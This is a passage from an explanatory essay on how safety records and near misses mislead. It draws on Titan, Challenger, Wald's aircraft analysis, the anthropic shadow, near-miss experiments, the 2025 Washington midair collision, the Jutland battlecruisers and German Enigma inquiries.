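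The record was also shorter than it looked, because OceanGate did not restart its dive count after it found a crack in an earlier hull and scrapped it. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) calls the count intentionally misleading, because it included 49 dives by the scrapped hull, and says it gave passengers an inflated sense of safety. The final hull had made only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before its first *Titanic* expedition.

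The fatal dive was number 88. Someone who counted all 87 earlier dives as successes would have put the risk per dive below 3.4%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The 13 dives to the wreck give an upper bound of 21%, and even this assumes that the hull stayed the same.

The hull of the submersible *Titan* changed over its series of dives. As *Titan* came up from the *Titanic* wreck at the end of dive 80, in July 2022, people aboard and in a small boat on the surface heard a loud bang. The NTSB concluded that layers of the hull had probably separated. OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, looked at the sensor data and told his director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens". *Titan* then reached the wreck twice more.

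Surviving those two dives was poor evidence that the hull was undamaged, because a hull with separated layers could also survive them, and this one did. The strain sensors provided better evidence, but OceanGate had plotted strain against time, which made it hard to compare dives. When the NTSB plotted strain against depth, it found that after dive 80 parts of the hull responded differently to pressure near the surface. The U.S. Coast Guard reports that the director of engineering noticed a shift in a few sensors and told Rush, who decided that the submersible had moved in its frame and ordered no further investigation.

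Three of the monitoring system's eight acoustic sensors were probably not working, and the system reset its data after each dive, which discarded the history of accumulating damage. OceanGate based its warning levels on earlier hulls and scale models built by other methods. OceanGate expected a failing hull to sound like those, but never tested a hull of the final design to destruction to check.

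The hull suffered more damage after dive 82, and the NTSB could not establish how. OceanGate had left *Titan* outdoors in Newfoundland, where water in the hull could have frozen. In 2023 it also towed the submersible about 2,900 nautical miles behind a ship, instead of carrying it on deck as before. The earlier dives were not evidence that the hull could withstand the outdoor storage or the towing.

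The frailty calculation changes a lot if an attack can damage a network that survives it. Suppose each attack a strong network survives has a 1 in 20 chance of leaving it weak. After ten survived attacks, the risk at the next one is about 7% instead of 3%. A longer record helps less and less, and the risk never falls below about 6%, because attacks keep weakening strong networks as weak ones drop out.

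Engineers can learn how a part wears by deliberately wearing out copies of it. For an acrylic submersible window of unusual shape, the American engineering standard requires testing five samples to destruction, putting another window through 1,000 pressure cycles, and running tests under sustained pressure. OceanGate originally aimed for a hull that would last 10,000 dives, but never measured how many the final design could survive. Wear can be visible before a failure, as it was on the eroded O-rings of the space shuttle's boosters, but this helps only if the owner treats it as damage.

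An old record may instead make a system look worse than it is now if its owners have repaired the weaknesses that attacks revealed. The shuttle's early flights, for example, made it look worse than it was once NASA had dealt with the causes of its accidents.

### Harmless doses and repeated warnings

Even a system that never wears out may meet a stronger attack than any it has survived. Scott Alexander illustrates this problem in *Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2024) with a patient who wants to try a new drug. A doctor warns that 100 mg might not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns against going higher, and the patient takes 250 mg and then 500 mg without harm. The patient now thinks the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

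Alexander argues that "maybe this thing that will happen eventually will happen now" does not count as a failed prediction. He applies this to people who warn about AI models trained with ever more computing power, whom critics mock because the previous models turned out to be safe.

The harmless doses do provide some evidence of safety. Suppose the doctor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that some dose up to 1,000 mg will kill the patient, with that 50% divided as in the table. The other 50% is the chance that the drug is lethal only at higher doses or not at all.

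| Dose | Initial probability that this is the first lethal dose | Risk of this dose after surviving the smaller ones |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | 10% | 10% |
| 250 mg | 10% | 11% |
| 500 mg | 10% | 12.5% |
| 1,000 mg | 20% | 29% |

After three harmless doses, the doctor should lower the probability that 1,000 mg is lethal from 50% to 29%. The patient is right that the drug now looks safer, but the next dose is riskier than any of the previous three because it is a larger step into a range nobody has tested.

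The more confident the doctor was that the first three doses would do harm, the more their harmlessness counts against the doctor's warnings. On the figures in the table, there was a 70% chance that all three would be harmless, so the outcome hardly counts against the doctor. If the doctor had given each dose an 80% chance of killing the patient, the chance of three harmless doses would have been 0.8%, and the patient would have good reason to ignore further warnings.

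Critics of such warnings can fairly reply that if a doctor gives no probabilities and names no threshold, a harmless dose can't prove the warning wrong. The doctor could repeat it at 2,000 mg and 20,000 mg about a drug that is no more dangerous than sugar. If the doctor would say the same about any new drug, the warning is no evidence that this one is dangerous. It may still be good advice, since a 10% chance of death outweighs most benefits, but the patient needs some other reason to believe the risk is 10%.

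The doctor could make the warning testable by giving a range. Suppose the doctor is 90% sure that the drug becomes lethal at some dose below 2,000 mg, and thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. If the patient survives 1,800 mg, the doctor's confidence should fall to 47%. If 2,000 mg is harmless too, the claim about this patient was wrong. Someone who warns that a better attacker will breach a network can likewise specify how skilled or well funded that attacker would have to be.

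A safer test would look for a sign that should appear before anyone dies. If the doctor expects the drug to damage the liver at half the lethal dose, a clean blood test at 500 mg would suggest that 1,000 mg is not lethal, provided the doctor is right about how the drug kills. OceanGate relied on an early sign of this kind when it expected an acoustic system to warn of a failing hull, but the system never gave an alert after dive 80.

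### Wald's damaged aircraft

A record can also mislead because it leaves out the failures. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald studied how to estimate the vulnerability of aircraft when analysts could examine only the ones that returned.

In one of Abraham Wald's worked examples, 400 aircraft go out and 20 do not return. Of the 380 that return, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, four have three, two have four and two have five. An analyst who looked only at the returning aircraft would count 102 hits, none of which had brought an aircraft down. Using the rule of three, the analyst would put the risk that a hit downs an aircraft below 3%.

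Wald assumed that no aircraft is lost without being hit and that an aircraft survives each hit with the same probability *q*. If 32 aircraft returned with one hit, about 32 / *q* must have received exactly one. If 20 returned with two, about 20 / *q*² must have received exactly two, and so on. Since 320 aircraft escaped unhit, the other 80 must all have been hit at least once:

32/*q* + 20/*q*² + 4/*q*³ + 2/*q*⁴ + 2/*q*⁵ = 80

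This gives *q* ≈ 0.85, so each hit had about a 15% chance of bringing the aircraft down. That is five times the upper limit the analyst on the airfield would have calculated.

The same reasoning applies to different parts of an aircraft. Suppose enemy fire hits 100 aircraft once each in the wings and another 100 once each in the engines. Only 60 of the second group return, compared with 95 of the first. The returning aircraft have more holes in their wings than in their engines, even though engine hits are eight times as likely to bring an aircraft down. Adding armour where the holes are most common would protect the wrong part. To avoid this mistake, an analyst needs to know or assume how the hits were distributed across all the aircraft, including those that were lost.

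The engineering firm's board might face the same problem if it asked a trade association to survey similar firms about how they had fared after intrusions. Firms that went bankrupt after losing their designs would not answer the survey. The board could correct for this only if it knew how many firms had been attacked.

### The anthropic shadow

Wald knew how many aircraft had taken off, but people who study human extinction have no similar count of planets. They also cannot find a human extinction in their own past, because nobody would be left to find it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes the historical record misleading about the worst natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.

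Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, which happens with probability *P*. If it happens, observers still exist afterwards with probability *Q*. Among the histories that end with observers, the share that contains the catastrophe is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening (*P*) and observers would have a 10% chance of surviving it (*Q*), only 9% of the histories with surviving observers include the catastrophe. Observers who estimated the danger from how often such catastrophes appear in histories like their own would therefore underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. As *Q* approaches zero, this factor grows without limit, so the record is least informative about the most destructive events. If observers were certain to survive, there would be no distortion.

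In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion and argues that the historical record is not biased in this way. The dispute is largely about whether our own survival counts as evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

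Suppose the probability of a catastrophe, *P*, is 50% on a dangerous hypothesis and 10% on a safer one, and the probability that observers survive a catastrophe, *Q*, is 10% on both. The probability that observers exist *and* find no catastrophe in their past is then 0.5 on the dangerous hypothesis and 0.9 on the safer one. This gives a likelihood ratio of 1.8 in favour of safety, the same ratio that someone who had never heard of the anthropic shadow would use. If we take the observers' existence for granted, the probabilities of a clean record become 0.91 and 0.99, and the ratio shrinks to 1.09. The shadow therefore appears only if we leave survival out of the evidence.

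Ignoring one's own survival as evidence is clearly a mistake when planets differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose half of all inhabited planets have a 1% risk of extinction each century and half have a 20% risk. After ten centuries, 89% of the planets that still have inhabitants are of the safer kind, as with the networks. Inhabitants who ignored their own survival would be too pessimistic, because they would estimate only a 50% chance that their planet is of the safer kind.

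The case is harder if every planet faces the same unknown risk. The universe may be so large that some observers would exist under either hypothesis, in which case somebody's survival is not evidence for either. If we reason as though we were picked at random from the observers who exist now, the ratio stays at 1.09. Some philosophers instead give more weight to hypotheses under which more observers like us exist, which returns the ratio to 1.8. Philosophers disagree about which rule is right.

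Researchers can avoid part of the dispute by using evidence that does not depend on human survival. Craters on the Moon record past impacts whether or not people lived through similar ones on Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *Is a Doomsday Catastrophe Likely?*, used the date the Earth formed. If catastrophes often destroyed whole planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike a planet less than once in a billion years.

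Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction*, used the fact that our species has lasted at least 200,000 years to set upper limits on its yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. If that risk were 1 in 87,000, our species would have had only a 10% chance of lasting that long. If it were 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been less than one in a million. They thought selection effects were unlikely to distort these limits seriously, partly because the limits are consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals, which do not depend on human survival in the same way.

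Their limits apply only to natural risks, which have probably not changed much over that time. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. Even if the risk of human extinction from them had stayed constant, surviving those years would by itself show only that the risk is below about 4% a year.

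## How people and safety organisations misread near misses

People who escape a disaster usually feel reassured or alarmed, and seldom calculate how close it came. Experiments suggest that their reaction depends heavily on how the event ended and how somebody described it to them.

### Experiments on near misses

In their first experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), a magazine article by Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, describes the story. The manager of an unmanned spacecraft project skips a review to save time. In the near-miss version, a design flaw causes trouble after launch, but the craft happens to be aligned with the sun in a way that lets it keep sending data. In the failure version, the alignment is unlucky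 and the data are lost.

Participants rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the one who succeeded, and both significantly higher than the one who failed. The manager made the same decisions in all three cases, and only luck separated the near miss from the failure. Some of the gap may exist because participants blamed the unlucky manager too harshly. But the near miss also revealed a design flaw, which participants hardly seemed to count against the manager.

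In a later experiment, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive on. A severe storm was 95% likely, and such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, so driving carried a 38% risk of losing the rover. Everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier storms that the rover had driven through safely. According to the magazine article, about 75% of that group drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

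The people who drove on could have had a good reason to lower their estimate of the risk. Suppose someone is 80% sure that the 40% figure is right and otherwise thinks the true figure is 5%. If the rover has survived three storms, the two possibilities become about equally likely, and the estimated chance of wheel failure in a storm falls from 33% to about 23%. Dillon and Tinsley considered this kind of explanation, but their analysis suggests that people with near-miss information felt that driving was less risky without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If so, many of them were accepting the same odds with less worry, which is harder to defend than revising the estimate.

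Expertise does not seem to prevent the effect. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes follow-up research on hurricanes that included members of the public and experts in risk analysis and natural disasters. In both groups, people who had experienced a near miss chose less insurance than those who had not, and some chose none. They were also less willing to evacuate. Dillon told the magazine that people may acknowledge the role of chance and still come to see a good outcome as "more of a sure thing".

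### Disasters that did not happen and disasters that almost did

A near miss can also make people more careful. Tinsley and colleagues found that people took more risks after a near miss they saw as a disaster that did not occur, and fewer after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened. This pattern held for hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels of expertise, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015).

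The engineering firm's head of security could therefore influence the board without telling it anything false. The board is more likely to relax if told that "intruders spent a weekend on our network and did not get the design files", and more likely to spend money if told that they got within two machines of the files. One of Schneier's readers made the same point about security budgets, noting that a manager can report either that attackers probed the network 10,000 times and never got in, or that they have probed it 10,000 times and will eventually find a weakness.

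A more frightening description isn't necessarily more accurate, and neither sentence tells the board how often such a weekend would end in a theft.

Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, studied why people react this way. Participants faced a hurricane threat after reading about a harmless earlier near miss, one with conspicuous bad consequences, or neither. Those who had read about the harmless near miss were less likely than either of the other groups to protect themselves. Their general willingness to take risks was no different, but they were more optimistic, which helped to explain their choices.

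Outside the laboratory, the evidence is more mixed. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes a study by Dow and Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina and struck North Carolina, and Hurricane Fran threatened the coast later that year. They looked for a "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore a warning because the last one was a false alarm, but did not find one. This does not directly contradict the experiments, because a hurricane that goes elsewhere gives people no reason to think that their house has withstood it.

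*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007. It found that airlines became safer after accidents, both their own and those of other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. This fits the experiments, although some of those less alarming incidents may have offered less to learn from.

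### Supporters and opponents of a technology

Supporters and opponents of a technology can both misread near misses. Plous (1991), in *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns*, gave both groups the same description of a breakdown that had not ended in catastrophe. Supporters focused on the safeguards having worked, while opponents focused on the breakdown itself. Both groups became more convinced of their original views.

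Two people who agree about how likely an event is under each hypothesis must move in the same direction when it happens, even if they start from very different beliefs. So the supporters and opponents either reasoned badly or disagreed about those likelihoods. Suppose a supporter thinks breakdowns are equally common in safe and unsafe technologies, but that safeguards contain 95% of them in a safe technology and only 60% in an unsafe one. For this person, a contained breakdown multiplies the odds of safety by

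0.95 / 0.60 ≈ 1.6

Suppose an opponent thinks that a safe technology would have had such a breakdown with probability 10% and an unsafe one with probability 50%, and that safeguards would contain 95% and 85% of them. The same event then multiplies the opponent's odds of safety by

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.50 × 0.85) ≈ 0.22

Both calculations are correct, but at least one of these people has the wrong figures. They disagree mostly about how often a safe technology breaks down, and engineers can often find evidence about that. It would also help to ask both sides for their figures before the next breakdown, because people who choose their figures afterwards can make almost any event support what they already believed.

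### Erosion in the shuttle's seals

The space shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings were meant to stop hot gas from escaping through the joints. In 1977, four years before the first shuttle flight, two NASA engineers urged a redesign because a gap opened in the seals under pressure. NASA did not follow their advice. On several later flights, hot gas eroded the O-rings or blew past them, but the shuttles returned safely. On Challenger's last flight, a seal failed completely, and all seven crew members died.

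Feynman found that NASA officials had treated the earlier flights as evidence that flying with eroded seals was safe. On one flight, the erosion had gone a third of the way through the O-ring's radius. An experiment had shown that a ring would not fail until it was cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three".

Feynman explained why this was wrong with the example of a bridge. Engineers may design a bridge to carry three times its expected load, in case the load turns out to be greater or the materials have flaws. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design did not allow for any crack. The O-rings were not supposed to erode either, and nobody understood why erosion was worse on some flights than on others, so it could have been three times as deep on the next flight.

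Officials also relied on a mathematical model of the erosion. The model rested on the assumption that the rubber lost depended only on heat, and its curve was fitted to data on a similar material. Some of those data points were twice as high as the curve, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising. Gas blowing past a ring also showed that the seal could fail even if the ring had not eroded all the way through.

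Feynman compared the officials' reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. This is slightly unfair to them, because a roulette player already knows the odds and learns nothing about the gun by surviving. The officials didn't know how strong the seal was, so a safe flight was some evidence that it would hold. But the erosion was much stronger evidence against the seal, because a seal that worked as designed would not have eroded.

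The record also contained a more specific warning. After the accident, the presidential commission, often called the Rogers Commission, compared the temperatures of flights with and without heat damage to the O-rings. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

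(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.3%

This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission could choose where to divide warm from cold after seeing the results. The evidence was still a good reason to worry about Challenger, which launched at 36°F, colder than any earlier flight. The evening before the launch, engineers and managers discussed temperature but considered mainly the flights with damage, some warm and some cold. Including the 17 undamaged flights, all at 66°F or above, would have made the pattern much clearer.

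### A crack that no longer counted as a failure

Feynman found the same habit in how NASA treated the shuttle's main engines, which played no part in the accident. As he understood the original rule, NASA could certify an engine for a given running time only after two sample engines had each run for twice as long without failing. NASA later applied the rule to individual parts, including a fuel pump whose turbine blades tended to crack. The earliest cracks appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power.

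NASA set the limit for these blades at 1,375 seconds. It defended this as cautious, because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking, and half of that would have been 1,900. Feynman identified three mistakes in this argument:

1. Two other turbines had run for at least 3,800 seconds, and between them they had 17 cracked blades.
2. The new limit equalled the time at which a crack had appeared, so the old safety factor of two had gone.
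3. Inspectors had found the crack at 1,375 seconds, but had last seen the blades uncracked at 1,100, so it could have formed at any time in between. Later experiments produced cracks as early as 1,150 seconds.

NASA also argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, whereas the US aviation regulator counted a crack as one. Feynman noted that no engine had yet failed by NASA's definition. He accepted that the argument might be right, since inspectors could replace cracked blades between flights if cracks always grew slowly enough. Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades, and no blade had broken. But this was weak evidence for a rule that had to hold on every flight, and the new definition removed the cracks from the record of failures.

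### How a warning becomes normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. Her account of the O-rings follows a cycle that repeated over several years:

1. Engineers found a sign of danger.
2. They formally acknowledged that the risk had increased.
3. They reviewed the evidence.
4. They and their managers officially accepted the risk.
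5. The shuttle flew again.

Each safe shuttle return made it easier to accept O-ring erosion on the next flight, because some erosion had come to seem normal. Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, contrary to the popular explanation that they had knowingly risked the crew's lives by breaking safety rules. The problem is therefore harder to fix, since enforcing the same procedures more strictly would not have helped much.

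Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks*, describe three theories people can hold about a run of successes. The first is that past success has no effect on the chance of future success. The second is that success makes future success less likely, because people become careless. The third is that it makes future success more likely, because it shows that the organisation is competent. A manager who believes the third theory can easily come to see an unused safety margin as waste. Starbuck and Milliken point out that engineers learn to give safety a high priority, while managers are expected to save money and make full use of equipment. Repeated success therefore gives managers an argument for reducing the margins that engineers built in.

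Success can be evidence of competence, as it was for the networks that survived ten attacks, but it can also lead people to weaken the system. Suppose the risk of losing a vehicle starts at 1 in 1,000 per flight, and after every safe flight managers cut costs in a way that raises the risk by 20%. They would have about a 67% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss. If they did, anyone who looked only at the results would see no reason to stop cutting costs, even though the risk on the 25th flight would be about 8%, or 80 times what it was at the start.

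### Close approaches before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided over the Potomac River near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The jet was approaching runway 33, and the helicopter was on Route 4, which passed beneath that approach. Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that a helicopter flying over the eastern shoreline at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would have been only about 75 feet below a landing aircraft.

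The table shows some of the earlier warnings listed in the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

| Source of the data | Period | Encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Radar data on commercial flights | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, of which 85 were within 1,500 feet and 200 feet |
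| Radar data on helicopter Routes 1 and 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 within 1,000 feet, and 348 within 500 feet |
| Pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 close calls among 16,116 reports |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 close calls among 172,518 reports |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | None among 24 reports |

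The long run of encounters without a collision was weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, about 350 harmless encounters within 500 feet would put the chance of a collision in each one below roughly 0.9%. Such encounters happened 5.6 times a month on average, so even a record with no collisions could not have ruled out a rate of one every two years.

An automated system at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, flagged 874 risky encounters near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. According to Homendy, the reviewers mainly considered whether anyone had broken a rule, not how likely a collision had been, so they could judge a dangerous encounter acceptable. They also did not normally look up the voluntary reports.

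The army's clean record was even less informative, because the army did not collect flight data from its helicopters for safety monitoring and pilots did not have to report near misses. A separate FAA radar analysis found that 260 of 523 helicopter flights on the part of Route 4 that included the collision site had exceeded the altitude limit at least once. Helicopter crews could also trigger a collision warning in an airliner without knowing it. One operator changed its procedures after learning that its helicopters had done so.

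There had been a very similar near miss in May 2013. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, a controller trying to separate a helicopter from a regional jet accidentally turned the helicopter the wrong way. The jet abandoned its landing, and both aircraft later landed safely. Controllers at the airport saw this as a disaster that had almost happened, and a working group proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4, but the FAA did neither. The group later asked the FAA to mark collision hotspots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used the term "hotspots" for places on the ground.

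Controllers often let helicopter pilots take responsibility for staying clear of aircraft they could see. Homendy testified that because this had repeatedly worked, controllers found it harder to notice when it was going wrong. The tower's operations manager at the time of the accident described a habit of "making it work" when traffic was heavy. That night, one controller was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes, although the tower had enough staff to divide the work.

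Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The close calls made up about 0.5% of the pilots' reports and 0.05% of the controllers' reports. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, notes that the first estimates of close encounters conflicted with later ones and the FAA had no standard definition of such an encounter. Reagan National even looked relatively safe on one common measure, which is how often the warning system on airliners tells pilots to climb or descend because another aircraft is too close. This happened 13.9 times per 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with a national average of 21.7.

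But that measure could not include the encounters that mattered most, because the system does not give these instructions to a descending aircraft below 900 feet, and the collision happened at about 278 feet. The radar data had no such limit, and all 85 of the closest encounters in it involved aeroplanes arriving at the airport, so the FAA should have known to examine arrivals.

### The cost of taking every near miss seriously

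Some organisations try hard to avoid these mistakes. In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley began to study what they called high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few accidents. Their examples included aircraft carriers, a nuclear power plant and US air traffic control. In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe (2001) say that such organisations are preoccupied with failure and treat a near miss as a sign of hidden danger, whereas others tend to treat it as proof that their safeguards work. In one well-known story, a sailor on an aircraft carrier reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent airborne aircraft to land elsewhere until the crew found the tool, and they publicly praised the sailor the next day.

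This probably encouraged other sailors to report their mistakes. It's less clear how much such habits reduce accidents, because the researchers chose organisations that already had good records. They would also need to know how many organisations had the same habits and still suffered disasters. Air traffic control was one of the original examples, so the Washington collision also shows that a safe record does not mean every part of an organisation has these habits.

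Acting on every near miss can be expensive or even dangerous. One of Schneier's readers mentions Hurricane Rita, which threatened Houston in 2005, soon after Hurricane Katrina devastated New Orleans. According to this reader, hundreds of thousands of people put themselves in greater danger by evacuating, and some died on the way.

People also learn to ignore frequent warnings. Air traffic controllers have an alarm that sounds when two aircraft may be in conflict, and Homendy's testimony cites an estimate that 81% to 87% of these alerts are a nuisance. In one study of 607 alerts, controllers near airports did not respond to 44% of them, and none of the ignored alerts led to an error. Ignoring most alerts was therefore reasonable, but the habit is risky when dangerous alerts sound the same. In the half hour before the Washington collision, the alarm was audible during 18 of the controller's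 radio transmissions. He responded to the final alert within about six seconds by asking the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet, and they said they could.

Suppressing nuisance alerts can also suppress useful ones. Designers set the 900-foot limit on the airliner's system partly to avoid unnecessary instructions during landing. In simulations of the Washington accident, a newer system that could give instructions down to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90%. The NTSB recommended that the FAA study whether it could safely lower the limit, since a lower limit might bring back some nuisance alerts.

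An organisation can limit these drawbacks by handling near misses according to how close they came. At one airport, fully investigating every encounter within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically would have meant about 390 investigations a month. The closest group, within 1,500 feet and 200 feet, had only about two a month. The FAA could have investigated each of those thoroughly and used the larger group to see where encounters were concentrated. The NTSB similarly recommended that the controllers' alarm show how severe a conflict is.

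## How armies and navies misread indecisive outcomes

After the Washington collision, investigators could examine both flights and the control tower. Armed forces seldom have such complete evidence about a battle, because the enemy holds the evidence from its own side. Officers can inspect the damage to their own ships, but they have to guess how close they came to sinking enemy ships and why the enemy broke off the fight.

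### Dogger Bank and Jutland

On 24 January 1915, British and German battlecruisers, fast warships with heavy guns, fought near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea. According to *Battle of Dogger Bank (1915)*, the British disabled the rearmost German ship, *Blücher*, and the Germans put the British flagship *Lion* out of action for months. Because of poor signalling, the other British ships stopped to finish off *Blücher*, and the rest of the German squadron escaped.

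One of the ships that escaped, *Seydlitz*, had nearly blown up. Warships stored propellant in magazines deep in the hull, and hoists lifted the charges to the gun turrets. If charges caught fire in a turret, flame could travel down the hoist and set off the magazine. History of War's *SMS Seydlitz* describes how a fire spread between two turrets when men tried to escape through a connecting hatch. Pump master Wilhelm Heidkamp saved the ship by flooding both magazines.

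The Germans treated this as a near disaster. They fitted automatic doors to the hoists, kept fewer charges in the turrets, and left some charges in their tins until the gunners needed them.

The British had lost no ships, and they mainly regretted that most of the Germans had got away. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, their commander, Vice Admiral David Beatty, concluded that his ships had fired too slowly. Crews began to pack extra propellant into spaces meant to protect against flash, and they left the anti-flash doors open in battle. *Gunnery Performance* reports that by late 1915 Admiral Jellicoe, who commanded the whole fleet, was telling Beatty that the push for speed was "being carried to excess".

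The British had received a warning of their own at the Battle of the Falkland Islands in December 1914, when a small shell set fire to charges on the cruiser HMS *Kent* and flame went down a hoist into the ammunition passage. According to a medal citation quoted by Royal Marines History (2019), Sergeant Mayes threw away a charge and flooded the compartment. The Western Front Association's *Battle of the Falklands 1914* says the hit nearly destroyed the ship. The navy rewarded Mayes, but the battlecruisers still became more careless with their charges. Perhaps their officers thought they could learn little about their own turrets from a fire beside a cruiser's smaller guns.

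The two fleets met again at Jutland on 31 May 1916. Three British battlecruisers, *Indefatigable*, *Queen Mary* and *Invincible*, blew up after only a few hits each. *Seydlitz* had another turret fire but survived again. In a first-hand account on Weapons and Warfare, one of the ship's officers recalls a telephone report that a turret was not answering and that smoke was coming from its speaking tube. He had received the same report at Dogger Bank, and he ordered the magazine flooded "almost mechanically".

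The number of ships lost is weaker evidence of a difference between the navies than it looks. Nine British and five German battlecruisers fought at Jutland. If all fourteen had been equally likely to explode, the chance that all three explosions would be on British ships was

(9 × 8 × 7) / (14 × 13 × 12) ≈ 23%

The British ships were also hit more often in the opening phase, at least 22 times against six for the German ships, according to Defence in Depth's *The Battle of Jutland* (2016). What happened after charges caught fire is more informative. History of War counts four British battlecruisers that had fires like the one on *Seydlitz* at Dogger Bank, and three of them were destroyed.

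Historians disagree about why the British ships exploded. After the second explosion, Beatty remarked that there seemed to be "something wrong with our bloody ships today". The usual explanation is that their armour was too thin, but *"Our Bloody Ships" or "Our Bloody System"?* (Lambert, 1998) questions this. According to *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*, Lambert blames the practice of stacking bags of cordite, the British propellant, inside the turrets to increase the rate of fire. The propellant itself may also have been a cause, since British charges came in silk bags that burned easily, whereas the Germans kept much of theirs in brass cases. The navy's inquiry after the battle reached no agreement.

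These explanations are compatible. Thin armour might let a shell into a turret, where exposed bags would catch fire, and open doors would then let the flame reach the magazine. If so, closing the doors might have saved the ships even with thin armour. *Gunnery Performance* notes that *Invincible* and *Queen Mary* fired fastest in the battlecruiser fleet, which fits Lambert's view. This is only modest support, because even if speed had made no difference, there was a 1 in 12 chance that the two fastest of the nine ships would both be among the three lost.

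The changes the German navy made after Dogger Bank probably helped its ships at Jutland, though History of War makes the stronger claim that they "almost certainly saved several German ships" there. *Seydlitz* had survived Dogger Bank without the changes because Heidkamp flooded the magazines, and an officer did the same at Jutland.

### The Enigma inquiries

In the Second World War, German forces enciphered much of their radio traffic with Enigma, a machine that scrambled letters with rotating wheels and a plugboard. Ratcliff, in *Delusions of Intelligence*, says the manufacturer advertised more than 15 million million possible substitutions for each letter. Trying them all at one a second would take about 475,000 years. Ratcliff (2003), in *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure*, argues that such numbers misled the Germans. The numbers show only that trying every possibility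 would fail, and codebreakers look for shortcuts.

The Germans had strong evidence almost from the start of the war that Enigma had been broken. *Der Fall WICHER*, Meyer's formerly secret history released by the US National Security Agency, describes what they found after conquering Poland in 1939. Captured Polish papers contained deciphered German messages, and other documents showed unusually high salaries for two mathematics students. Prisoners confirmed that the Poles had read Enigma, but could not or would not explain how.

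German experts re-examined the Enigma machine and found a weakness in how operators sent each message's starting position. They doubted that the Poles had exploited it, because this would have required a special machine or a long punched-card operation. As a precaution, they changed the procedure in 1940 and used more plugs. Years later, two Polish officers told them that Enigma had been read before the war, but that a German change had stopped it. The interrogator did not bother to ask how it had been done, and the Germans concluded that there was no current threat.

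In August 1943 an agent in the US Navy Department reported that the Americans were reading orders to U-boats. That month the German navy also noticed that Allied forces had visited all its U-boats' meeting places over several days. It preferred to blame radar and treason. It conceded that the Allies had almost certainly read the ciphers for a short time that year, but thought the Allies could have done so only with captured or betrayed keys.

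The German navy's suspicion of betrayal was reasonable. Documents found in Paris showed that in the early 1930s the French had bought keys to another German cipher from a man inside the armed forces, whom the Germans never identified. But the navy had also introduced a procedure that required a codeword known only to an officer on each boat. Each such safeguard should have made theft a less plausible explanation for later leaks, but the navy assumed that the enemy must have obtained the codeword too.

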